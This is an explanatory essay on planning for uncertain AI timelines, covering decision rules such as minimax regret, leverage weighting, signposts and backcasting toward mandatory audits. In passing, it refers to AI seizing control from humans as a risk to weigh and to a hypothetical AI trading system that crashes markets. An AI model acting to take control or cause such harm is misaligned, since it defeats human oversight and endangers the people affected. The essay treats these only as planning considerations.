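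Swings in both directions can show the opposite fault, overreacting to each new piece of evidence. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, her squared changes will add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the question is settled. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A fall to 20% followed by a rise to 60% already adds up to 0.25 (0.09 + 0.16), before the final move to 0% or 100%. One such path could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose estimates regularly move this much is overreacting. The AI Futures Project's dates have swung widely enough to raise the suspicion of overreaction. But its updates often changed both the model and the threshold, so comparing its median dates can't confirm or rule that out. Publishing the probability of one fixed event in every update would let people check.

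A planner can reasonably raise expert forecasts of benchmark scores for the next year or two, since the same groups' forecasts have been too low several times. The record doesn't justify the same correction for employment, economic growth or public concern, where forecasters were about right or expected too much.

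## How much should a plan allow for an unlikely timeline?

A planner can't decide what share of her budget to spend on the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years just from knowing that its probability is 20%. She also needs to know what each plan would achieve if AI came early and if it came late.

### One table and two decision rules

Suppose a foundation wants to make the arrival of transformative AI safer. A short-term plan would pay for security measures and safety tests that are ready within two years. A long-term plan would train students and build new research fields. A split plan would do some of each. The payoffs in this table are invented for illustration, and higher numbers mean that the plan does more good:

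| Plan | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 12 years | AI arrives in 30 years | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Long-term | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Split | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If the planner gives the early scenario probability p and treats the two later ones as equally likely, the expected values are 3 + 7p for the short-term plan, 9 − 9p for the long-term plan and 7 for the split plan. The long-term plan is best while p is below 22%, the split plan is best from 22% to 57%, and the short-term plan is best above that. So a planner who puts early arrival at 10% and maximises expected value will choose the long-term plan, which achieves nothing if AI arrives early.

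The split plan does well here because the payoffs reflect diminishing returns, so the first million dollars spent on each kind of work achieves more than the last. If results were proportional to spending, dividing the money equally would give payoffs of 5, 6 and 6. That plan would never beat both of the others on expected value, so the planner should put everything into one of them. Diminishing returns are common in practice. For example, a company's first security review usually finds the worst holes.

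Minimax regret is a rule that needs no probabilities. A plan's regret in a scenario is its shortfall from the best available plan there:

regret = best payoff in that scenario − payoff of the chosen plan

The long-term plan has a regret of 10 if AI arrives in three years, because it scores 0 and the short-term plan would have scored 10. The planner picks the plan whose largest regret, shown in the last column, is smallest. This is the split plan, which never scores more than 3 points below the best plan for the timeline that occurs.

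In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes trace the rule to the statistician L. J. Savage. He thought it practical when people have only a vague idea of the probabilities and at least one plan keeps the largest possible loss acceptably small. If the possible loss is human extinction, there may be no such plan.

Ignoring probabilities can also lead to strange choices. If the payoffs in the early scenario were ten times as large, the split plan's largest regret would rise to 30, and the rule would pick the short-term plan even if the chance of early arrival were one in a million. Lempert and colleagues accept that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely events with large consequences. One remedy is to divide each regret by the best payoff in its scenario. The split plan then never loses more than 30% and is again the best choice, but only because losing 30%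 in a catastrophe counts as no worse than losing 30% in a quiet future.

The choice can even depend on a plan that nobody adopts. Suppose the original table also included an emergency plan that yields 16 if AI arrives in three years and nothing otherwise. The split plan's largest regret would rise to 9 while the short-term plan's stayed at 8, so the rule would now pick the short-term plan, although neither plan has changed. Anyone who wanted more short-term work could therefore get it by proposing an extreme plan.

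Planners are safer using regret as a check on expected value. If early arrival has a 20% chance, choosing the split plan over the long-term plan lowers expected value only from 7.2 to 7 and cuts the largest regret from 10 to 3, which is a good trade. At a 2% chance, the same cut in regret lowers expected value by 1.8 points, and a planner could reasonably choose the long-term plan instead.

### Weighting by leverage

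A scenario can deserve more weight than its probability if work would achieve more there. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and work achieves five times as much in that scenario as in the later ones. Its weight is

(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 56%

The planner can replace the probability in the table with this weight, as long as the payoffs measure the share of the achievable good that each plan does in a scenario. The split plan then beats the short-term plan by 7 to 6.9. If the payoffs already reflect the greater value of early work, she should use 20% to avoid counting that advantage twice.

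The weights can also guide how to divide a budget. If every doubling of spending on a scenario adds the same amount of benefit, the best division is in proportion to the weights, so 56% of the money should go to early arrival. If returns diminish more slowly, the scenario with the larger weight should get a larger share. Work that helps in both scenarios counts towards both.

The difficult part is estimating leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, defines it as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right. The note compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People who think short timelines offer more leverage usually argue that few others are preparing for them, and that AI is more likely to seize control from humans if it arrives soon.

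Forethought accepts both points but adds that later arrival gives the field time to grow and understand the problem better. The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two contributors estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth about 30% to 50% more if full automation came by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. They gave lower values for 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then.

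In the example, if work in the early scenario reduces the risk of takeover five times as much but the later future is worth 30% to 50% more, leverage falls from 5 to between 3.3 and 3.8, and the weight on early arrival falls from 56% to between 45% and 49%. But the contributors' figures are little more than guesses. The contributors say they could easily have reached the reverse ranking with a slightly different model or by making the estimates on another day.

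Leverage also depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers can start work immediately, so Forethought suggests that they concentrate on shorter timelines. Funders probably have more leverage around 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For people who work on other problems, such as preventing coups that use AI, the note tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover. The right weight for a timeline therefore differs from person to person, even if everybody agrees on the probabilities.

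### Work that takes years to pay off

A project that finishes too late can't benefit from the high leverage of an early scenario. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord says that after publishing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, he thought there wasn't enough time to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, from planning it to reaching enough readers, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A new book would therefore keep 80% of the expected value it would have without a deadline. For somebody whose median date for transformative AI is 2030, it would keep less than half.

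Long projects can also compound. If a project's value grows by a fraction g each year, and transformative AI has a chance h of arriving in any year and making it useless, waiting another year multiplies the expected value by

(1 + g) × (1 − h)

Forethought reports that the effective altruism movement, which has supplied many people and much money to AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Growth of 10% makes up for an annual chance of up to 9% that transformative AI arrives, and growth of 25% makes up for a chance of up to 20%. Ord's one-in-five chance over five years is about 4% a year, so on his numbers it is worth continuing to build the movement. This assumes that growth continues and that a larger movement still has useful things to do. If governments have taken on the best projects by then, a movement twice the size may achieve less than twice as much.

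Ord's examples of compounding are successes. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Other organisations founded that year will have closed without achieving much, so we should expect a typical project to grow more slowly. Ord also recognises that work on AI safety is worth more now because few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

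The choice of plan also depends on how well its work transfers to other timelines. One commenter on the Forethought essay expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes later, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early. If the short-term plan in the table scored 6 and 5 in the later scenarios instead of 4 and 2, it would be the best choice once the probability of early arrival passed 33%, instead of 57%. Researchers who learn to test today's systems, for example, can go on to test their successors. An investment in today's leading AI companies may not transfer as well, because a later arrival leaves time for a crash or for competitors to overtake them.

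### Testing a plan until it fails

Three plans and three dates leave out most of what could happen. Robust decision making is the method behind the proposal to test climate policies in thousands of simulated futures. In the full version that Lempert and colleagues set out in their book, analysts look for plans with small regret across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of different groups. The method has four steps:

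1. **Propose a plan.** It can be the plan that an organisation already has.
2. **Run it across many futures.** A simulation varies everything outside the planner's control and records how well the plan does each time.
3. **Find where it fails.** The computer searches for the futures with the largest regret.
4. **Amend the plan and run it again.** The new version usually fails somewhere else, so the analysts repeat the process until they can accept the failures that remain.

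Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this with policies for economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They began with fixed policies, from staying the course to a crash effort, and found that none was robust. They then tried policies that set environmental targets for ten years ahead and adjusted each year to meet them. After finding the worst future for one of these, they added a safety valve that took account of costs. The new policy did well across a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the results. They then asked RAND colleagues to invent surprises and tested the policy against those.

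A government could test a new AI safety agency the same way, without first agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose the agency's first plan is to hire 20 specialists a year for ten years. The simulations might show that this plan usually fails when transformative AI arrives within four years and companies refuse to let outsiders test unreleased systems. The agency could then negotiate access now and arrange to borrow specialists from universities in an emergency. The next round might show that the revised plan fails when nothing dramatic happens for 15 years and the government cuts the budget. To guard against that, the agency could take on useful routine work, such as checking the AI systems that hospitals buy.

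The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* describes the aim of such methods as confidence in a decision rather than in a model. But a model still produces the futures used to test the decision, and Lempert and colleagues admit that there are no widely accepted standards for judging a simulation built for this purpose. They advise including doubtful futures and removing them later if necessary, since a plan can't be tested against a future that planners have left out. This is a good rule for fringe timelines, which planners tend to exclude too early. For AI, however, the simulation would need assumptions about returns to research and how governments react, and an error in either could make a fragile plan look robust.

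### Pathways and signposts

The best policy in that demonstration changed over time. Adaptive pathways, a related method, arranges possible actions in a sequence and specifies when to move from one to the next. A town with a growing flood risk might rely on its existing drains, then install local pumps, then build a regional pumping station, and finally stop people from building on the lowest land. Each measure works only up to a certain amount of rain. The town doesn't need to predict the year rainfall will reach that level, but it has to start on the next measure early enough to have it ready by then.

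A plan for AI can include signposts, which are observable events agreed in advance as triggers for revising it. In the 2026 RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues propose two that should lead governments to reconsider any plan that assumes AGI will arrive late. The first is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the second is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Large language models drafted most of the report's text, and its human authors directed the work, checked the facts and revised the drafts.

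Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of different policies to different kinds of evidence:

- **Security and safety** measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before release. A system that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale, so these measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- **Research and infrastructure** investment should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.
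- **Help for workers** can wait for measurable effects on jobs, wages and productivity, but governments have to build the systems that deliver it beforehand.

The recommendation for workers may not be urgent enough. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes disruption will be spread over several years, and that if many jobs were automated suddenly, displaced workers could have no comparable work to retrain for.

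A signpost also needs a reliable measurement. METR's tests aren't reliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so they can't show when AI can complete projects that last weeks. Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads, but leading work under human supervision may not count as substantially automating it. A government could end up arguing about definitions when it should be changing its plan. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to agree on a standard way to track automation internally. They expect resistance, since a company that was the only one to publish such figures could help its competitors or attract regulators.

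Planners also disagree about whether a signpost should trigger a response automatically. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a two-day workshop in July 2026, where 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations looked for policies worth starting whether AI advances slowly or quickly. Some wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

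Sarma and colleagues are also wary of automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that people will dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would use signposts to prompt a new assessment without committing anyone to a particular action.

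That makes sense for a decision such as whether to restrict a new model, but it is less convincing for unemployment insurance. Governments already measure unemployment regularly, and paying people who have lost their jobs is appropriate whether the cause is AI or a recession. The history of ignored milestones could also support automatic triggers, since officials who had promised only to reassess could do nothing again. A reasonable compromise is to make a response automatic when the measurement is reliable and a false alarm would do little harm, and to require a prompt public review otherwise.

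### Should governments plan for the worst?

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest situations that could result. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be more disruptive, possibly within the current presidential term. They want leaders to be ready to change strategy, whether or not those leaders expect rapid progress.

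The three examples show that failing to prepare can be harmful, but all of them are crises that happened. To decide how much preparation is worthwhile, we would also have to count the expensive preparations governments made for crises that never came.

A Canadian exercise reached a similar conclusion. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa in March 2025 to discuss five AI scenarios for 2030, from stalled progress to superintelligence that nobody can control. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, concludes that governments would be imprudent to remain unprepared for AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years, even if it is reasonable to doubt that timeline.

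However, the ways to prepare for a scenario differ widely. Among other measures, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend protecting computer systems against attack, which would be useful even if AI progress stalled. They also recommend preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. That could be essential in the worst scenario, but it would delay new medicines and other benefits if the danger turned out to be small. The measures that would do the most harm if the worst scenario didn't happen need a stronger justification than the possibility that it will.

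Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. If governments prepare and it arrives in 2050, they will have trained specialists and built testing systems earlier than necessary, but both will still be useful. However, money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

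The same report warns that, taken to extremes, this reasoning could justify almost any spending, since supporters of any programme can point to a catastrophe it might prevent. Planners can guard against this by asking how much a programme would reduce the danger. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance and would cost $1 trillion, which makes the expected loss $10 billion. A $1 billion programme is worth buying if it lowers the chance to 0.8%, which saves $2 billion on average, but not if it lowers the chance only to 0.99%, which saves $100 million on average.

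Planning for early arrival can also damage credibility. Ord expects that when 2027 comes, some people will treat the scenario named after that year as a failed prediction. In his Forethought essay, he worries that people who warn of catastrophic risks could have lost much of their influence by 2035, when governments might need their advice. Suppose this loss lowers the short-term plan's payoffs in the table from 4 and 2 to 0 and −2. The plan is then the best choice only if early arrival is at least 73% likely. Planners can avoid much of the damage by publishing a range of dates and explaining which preparations would be worthwhile even if AI came late.

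Ord's advice depends on who is planning. He recommends hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. Specialists who work on making the transition to AI go well already hedge strongly, and he suspects that some have gone further and are betting on early arrival, though he can't be sure because nobody has a full picture of all their work.

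If early arrival deserves 56% of the weight and returns diminish as in the budget example, a government that spends 2% of its AI budget preparing for it should spend more, and a research community that spends 90% on it should move some people to longer projects. Individuals don't have to split their own time, because one researcher can work on tests for next year's systems while another trains students. Each should consider what the others are already doing, since an extra person helps most where few people are working.

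Longer projects also need to suit a world that may differ from today's. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, unemployment may be high, the public may feel much more strongly about AI, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore suggests being more open to policies that couldn't succeed today, and less enthusiastic about those that depend on today's companies and politicians.

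### When a warning comes too late

A signpost helps only if it appears early enough for people to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out before the danger arrives. A company might tighten its security in a few weeks. According to Sarma and colleagues, building retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job requires years of legislation and administration. If AI goes from automating half of AI research to transforming the economy in eight months, waiting for the halfway mark leaves enough time to tighten security but not to build those programmes and benefits.

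Adding a plan to the table shows how much this matters. Suppose the foundation follows the long-term plan but switches to short-term work when a signpost appears. If the warning comes early enough to gain 6 points in the early scenario, and a false alarm loses one point in the latest, the plan scores 6, 8 and 9. It then has the highest expected value when the chance of early arrival is between 8% and 58%. If the warning comes so late that the foundation gains only 1 point in the early scenario, the plan is never the best choice. When the chance of early arrival is below 22%, the foundation would do better not to watch for signposts, and above that it should start short-term work immediately.

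One solution is to use an earlier signpost, such as AI automating a quarter of research instead of half, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and the earlier signpost appears in every future where AI arrives early and in 30% of the others. When it appears, the chance of early arrival rises to 45%. A later signpost that appears in only 5% of the other futures would raise the chance to 83%. In the original table, 83% justifies the short-term plan, but 45% justifies only the split plan. The earlier signpost therefore supports a partial response, such as hiring more testers, but not abandoning all long-term work.

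Planners also have to check their indicators often enough. Anthropic's figure rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, so an annual review could miss most of a rise toward a threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators in real time, as financial traders do. Even so, they concede that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready if AI matches humans by 2029, and they advise prioritizing those that governments can carry out quickly.

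For any slower response, the time-consuming part has to be done before the signpost appears. Many participants at the Partnership on AI workshop doubted that their proposals would be enough in the fast scenario. One of the more popular ideas was to expand existing American programmes such as Medicare and Social Security, because there might not be time to create new ones. A government that wants to be able to increase such payments within weeks has to pass the law, set aside the money and test the payment system while most people still have jobs.

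## What does backcasting offer?

Backcasting means working back from a chosen future. For example, a government can decide when to start preparing for a sudden wave of job losses by imagining a finished system for raising unemployment payments, then counting back through the time needed to test it, fund it and pass the law.

WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* uses road traffic to show how backcasting differs from forecasting. Suppose a transport agency forecasts that traffic will grow by 50% in ten years. It builds more roads, people drive on them, and the forecast comes true partly because the agency acted on it. An agency using backcasting could start from a goal that extending the trend would not produce, such as cutting traffic by 20%, and ask where people would have to live and work, and how they would have to travel, to make that possible.

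### A method for breaking trends

Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, proposed this way of planning for electricity in 1976. Most forecasters at the time extrapolated the growth in energy use and concluded that countries would need many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. According to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), Lovins assumed that future demand would depend mainly on current policy decisions. If that is right, a government that forecasts demand is partly forecasting its own behaviour, so it might as well start by deciding what it wants. The "soft energy paths" that Lovins and others studied started from a future society that used little energy and relied on renewable sources.

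John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method "energy backcasting" in 1982 and turned Lovins's principles into six steps. The central step was to model the whole economy in the final year and then calculate how much energy it would use. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different energy futures were and what each would mean for society and the environment, not to produce a blueprint. In *Futures under glass* (1990), he extended the method to environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead and noted that planners can also start from a future they want to avoid.

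In 1996 the Swedish researcher Dreborg wrote that backcasting suits problems that are complex and persistent, require major change, are partly caused by current trends, and have side effects that markets fail to deal with. There also has to be enough time to develop alternatives. AI fits most of this description. Companies that race one another, for example, have little reason to pay for safety research that mostly benefits everyone else. But there may not be enough time, because AI could transform the world within a few years.

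Dreborg also thought that people's ideas of what is possible could be a major obstacle to change. Wilson similarly argues in *Integrated Backcasting* (2006) that people who backcast treat problems as something they can solve by choice, while forecasters let current trends limit the solutions. By 2003 Robinson was inviting ordinary residents to take part, an approach he called second-generation backcasting. Residents of the Georgia basin in western Canada used a computer model to describe the future they wanted and see its consequences. They changed their choices if they didn't like the consequences, so the goal could change during the exercise.

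Another argument for starting at the end is that the number of possible futures grows as planners look further ahead. If events can go three ways at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible paths. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) argues that choosing one future first leaves fewer paths to consider. That makes the work manageable, but many routes could lead to the same future, and a planner who finds one may have missed a better one.

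### The steps

A backcast for AI policy could go like this:

1. Choose an end state and a date. The description should be specific enough that people can tell whether they have reached it. "Safe AI" is too vague, but "every company that trains the most capable models has passed an independent audit in the past year" is clear.
2. List what must be true just before that. For instance, there must be auditors who know how to test the models, and companies must have to let them in.
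3. Repeat the second step for each item on the list until the answers describe the world today.
4. Mark the obstacles, and write down who could take each step and who would resist it.
5. Check the path forwards. Starting from today, ask whether each step could follow from the one before under several different scenarios.

The second and third steps give the method its name, but they have the fewest instructions. Quist compared four versions of backcasting. Two had no separate step for working backwards, and the other two had one but named no tools for it. So two teams with the same goal could produce different paths, and it would be hard to show that either had made a mistake.

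Planners can also easily mistake one option for a necessary condition. Companies might let auditors in because a law requires it, because their insurers insist, or because large customers won't buy unaudited models. A planner who lists only the law may give up too early if the law fails.

The forward check can catch some of these errors. The futurist Hines describes a project that began with scenarios for 2090 and worked back to 2060, then to 2035. His team then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility. In Sweden, Höjer and Mattsson also put a forecast at the beginning, because a backcast is unnecessary if existing trends already lead to the goal.

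### Audits under two timelines

Suppose a government wants mandatory audits of AI developers to be working before transformative AI arrives. Writing a standard takes a year, passing a law takes two, training auditors takes two, and a trial takes one, or six years in all. These durations are invented. The table counts back from arrival in 12 years and in three:

| Stage | Length | Latest start if AI arrives in 12 years | Latest start if AI arrives in 3 years |
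|---|---|---|---|
| Write a standard | 1 year | 6 years from now | 3 years ago |
| Pass a law | 2 years | 7 years from now | 2 years ago |
| Train auditors | 2 years | 9 years from now | Today |
| Run a trial | 1 year | 11 years from now | 2 years from now |

With 12 years, the government can finish if it starts within the next six. With three years, it can't do the stages one after another, because the auditors would have to start training today under a law that doesn't exist.

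The government can save time by doing some stages at the same time. If it starts on the standard and the law today, it can begin training auditors when the standard is ready in a year and run the trial when they finish two years later, so the whole process takes four years. The law is ready a year before the trial needs it, so passing it faster wouldn't help, but shortening the training would. If the government could recruit people who already test software for security flaws and train them in one year, it would finish in three years, with no room for delay. It could also skip the trial, but then the auditors' first attempt would be a real audit, when mistakes could do the most harm.

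Waiting six years, as in the 12-year column, is safe only if the government knows when transformative AI will arrive. Toby Ord's distribution for its arrival has a median 12 years away and about a one-in-five chance within five years. If the probability rises evenly between those points, a six-year process has about a 76% chance of finishing in time if it starts today, but only a 50% chance if it starts in six years. The four-year version, started today, has about an 84% chance. A planner should therefore compare the length of the process with the whole distribution instead of subtracting it from the median.

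Delays are another reason to start early. If each of the four stages has an independent 80% chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that all four do is 41%.

Illinois is allowing less time than the example does. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audits of AI developers start in 2028, about a year and a half later. The government in the example, doing one stage at a time, would take three years from passing the law to the end of the trial. Illinois could meet its schedule if existing firms already have the skills, or its first audits may end up serving as the trial. The comparison leaves out the time legislators spent on the bill before the governor signed it.

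People may estimate such durations more realistically if they plan backwards. *Backward Planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports four experiments in which people planned a task backwards, forwards or in no particular order. Those who planned backwards expected to finish later, which made their predictions less over-optimistic in the experiment that compared them with actual completion times. They also seemed to pay more attention to obstacles and interruptions. These were personal tasks, and a legislature can be delayed in many more ways than a student can. But in both cases people usually make the mistake of imagining each step going well and forgetting what could happen between steps.

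When Robinson applied backcasting to energy, he could choose a year decades away and ask what an energy system might look like by then. People preparing for transformative AI don't choose when it arrives and don't know how long they have, so they may need a more modest version of their goal that they can reach early and improve later, such as voluntary audits of the three largest companies.

### A workshop on good futures

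On 12 June 2024 in Washington, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to current decisions, tried backcasting on AI policy. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, executive-branch officials, and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had a connection to RAND or the institute. Their task was to leave catastrophes aside and explain how AI could lead to a broadly desirable world.

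Planners often let participants write their own goals, but a one-day workshop was too short for that, so the organisers supplied two scenarios for 2045. They adapted the first, *Rising Choir*, from a winning entry in a competition run by Existential Hope, a programme of the nonprofit Foresight Institute. In this future, AI never becomes AGI. People vote directly on everything from local drinking fountains to international treaties, using an open-source AI system that collects their opinions and proposes compromises. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. RAND's staff wrote the second, *The Singularis*, to balance it with a less decentralised world. In it, people with AI implants live peacefully beside people without them. Everyone works about ten hours a week and receives a basic income.

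Each scenario went to a different group. The participants had to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had made the world flourish, to the surprise of people in 2025. Lempert and colleagues report that the organisers asked them:

- What were the key actions between 2025 and 2030?
- How did later events play out?
- Which surprises helped or got in the way?

The answers were to cover science and technology, values and communities, and the economy and institutions. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed someone from each group as if that person had written the book.

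Over lunch, historians from the Long Run Institute presented three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The first covered machines that replaced workers and the political movements that followed. The second covered technologies that were slow to raise productivity, such as electricity, and the stock market bubbles that new inventions caused. The third covered monopolies and how governments learned to regulate them, including the American food and drug law of 1906, which reformers won after journalists exposed unsafe products. The groups then spent another hour revising their paths.

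In the morning, the *Singularis* group found a fairly concrete route. Patients with chronic illnesses or disabilities would ask for AI implants as treatment, regulators would approve them, and some implants would gradually give people abilities that nobody has today. This raised practical questions about who would be allowed an implant and where treatment ends and enhancement begins. The *Rising Choir* group spent much of its time disputing the scenario. Participants doubted that such a decentralised system could develop when a few large companies controlled AI, or that countries with different laws on data and speech would share it.

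They also doubted the twentyfold growth, because new technology has not always raised productivity and populations in several rich countries and China may shrink. Working backwards makes this doubt more precise. To grow twentyfold between 2025 and 2045, the economy has to grow by about 16% a year. If it grows by only 3% a year until 2035, it then needs 31% a year for the next decade. Anyone who believes in the scenario should be able to explain when and why growth takes off.

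After lunch, both groups turned to broader questions. The *Rising Choir* group considered whether twentieth-century institutions would suit the new technology, and whether an economic or political shock might lead people to replace them. The *Singularis* group discussed how large companies could use fears about AI to get rules that keep out competitors. It also worried that governments had few sources of technical advice outside those companies. At the end, participants called for regulation that adapts quickly, a new approach to monopolies and more international cooperation.

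Lempert and colleagues think the history helped people to imagine larger changes, but we can't tell from the workshop whether it did. The groups were discussing their scenarios for the second time that afternoon, so they might have moved on from their initial objections without any history. The organisers recognise this and recommend surveying participants before and after, and comparing workshops with and without the case studies. They would also let participants write their own scenarios, perhaps over two days, give the scenarios more detail and data, and invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens and marginalised communities.

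The results are also less specific than the method should allow. The organisers wanted participants to note which early steps the two paths had in common, since those might make sense in either future. The published account has no dated list of steps for either path. It gives broad themes, such as flexible regulation and international cooperation, which many people would have recommended without imagining 2045. The account may also include later ideas. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may need less capital, but DeepSeek's cheap models became widely known only in January 2025.

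### Theories of victory

People who work on catastrophic risks from AI reason in a similar way when they write theories of victory. Convergence Analysis argues that these may guide strategy better than threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, because planning for one outcome is easier than avoiding many. But planners still need threat models for the fourth step of a backcast, since each threat is a way the path could fail.

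Convergence Analysis suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, useful for deciding what to do, and sustainable. To be sustainable, it must keep the risk falling after victory, because even a small constant risk adds up over a century. A sustainable outcome may be harder to reach, so Convergence Analysis accepts that people might first pursue an easier one to gain time.

Hobbhahn and colleagues sketch six ways the arrival of transformative AI could go well. In one, making AI safe turns out to be easy, and in another, the first powerful system happens to be safe. In the other four, many technical and political safeguards work together, an accident leads to strict regulation, the United States and China cooperate, or a government project gets far enough ahead to take its time over safety. Räuker and Aird sort theories of victory into five categories that largely overlap with these.

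Working backwards shows which of these are useful as plans. Nobody can take a step that makes the first powerful system safe by luck, so that story fails the second test. The accident story does include steps people can take. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' version, an AI trading system causes a stock market crash, and governments respond by requiring every advanced system to pass a long list of tests. Somebody must first write those tests and train people to run them. The audit example suggests that this takes years, while public anger about a crash may last only months. Supporters of regulation would therefore have to do the technical work before the accident, without knowing whether one will happen.

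Foresight Institute took a similar approach to benefits in *AI Pathways* (2025), asking what it would take to reach two desirable futures. In the Tool AI future, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by using powerful systems that assist them and have little freedom to act alone. The d/acc future (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) prioritises technologies that protect people and spread power. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing experts, and included timelines and what would help or hinder each path.

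Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus to turn milestones on the paths into forecasting questions. This is a good way to carry out the forward check, because the people who forecast a milestone don't have to be the ones who want it to happen. Critics can also test the details. One reader objected that the d/acc future relies on batteries to keep communities running through power cuts, when storing several days' electricity in batteries is still far too expensive. If so, the path needs either an earlier step in which batteries become much cheaper or another way for communities to store power.

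### What happened to the Dutch projects

The best evidence on what backcasting achieves comes from the Netherlands, where Quist studied three projects five to ten years after they ended. Two belonged to a 1990s government programme on sustainable technology, and the third was part of an international project on households. In all three, people from companies, government, research and public interest groups worked together to describe a sustainable future and agree on what to do next.

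One project looked for alternatives to meat. Its vision for 2040 was to replace 40% of meat with new protein foods, and 30 researchers and nine institutes took part (TU Delft, 2007). Years later, Quist found considerable follow-up. Researchers had started new programmes, and companies had invested in developing and selling products. A second project, on combining farming with nature, recreation and water management, also led to many activities, mostly in research. The third project, on how households could eat more sustainably, led to very little.

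*The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting: From vision to niche* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) reports that even the successful projects had not transformed anything after five to ten years. The activities were first steps in small areas, mostly funded by government. If transformative AI is three years away, a workshop that takes five years to lead to a few research programmes is too slow.

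Quist also found that the successful projects had senior people in the participating organisations who protected them, somebody who championed the vision, and participants who contributed money or a lot of unpaid time. A single vision worked better than several, and a strong academic focus got in the way. This suggests that an AI workshop should include people who can spend a budget, and should put somebody in charge of the next step.

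Three projects are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered. Quist had also worked on the meat and household projects, so he understood them well but had little distance from them. We also don't know what would have happened without backcasting. Companies might have developed meat substitutes anyway, and the organisers may have attracted people who already planned to do so.

### Unlikely, outdated or disputed goals

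Backcasting shows how people could reach a future, but not how likely they are to reach it. RAND's exercise could encourage overconfidence, because an author who explains how something happened has to treat it as certain. Planners can correct for this by estimating each step's chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. Suppose the audit standard has a 90% chance, the law 40%, the training 80% and the trial 90%. The chance of completing the whole path is then 26%, and raising the law's chance to 60% would raise the total to 39%. When the government does several stages together, a faster law saves no time, but the law is still the step most likely to stop the plan, so planners need to estimate both how long each step takes and how likely it is to succeed.

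The goal may also be out of date by the time anyone reaches it. *Rising Choir* assumes that regulation and technical limits will keep AI short of AGI until 2045, yet many forecasters now expect AGI years before that. Similarly, an audit standard written today could test for the wrong dangers in six years. This is a good reason to aim for abilities that will remain useful, such as a legal right to inspect new models and staff who can design new tests, and to choose the tests later. The goal can also change. In the Dutch projects, people adjusted the vision as they joined or left, and it still gave them a common direction.

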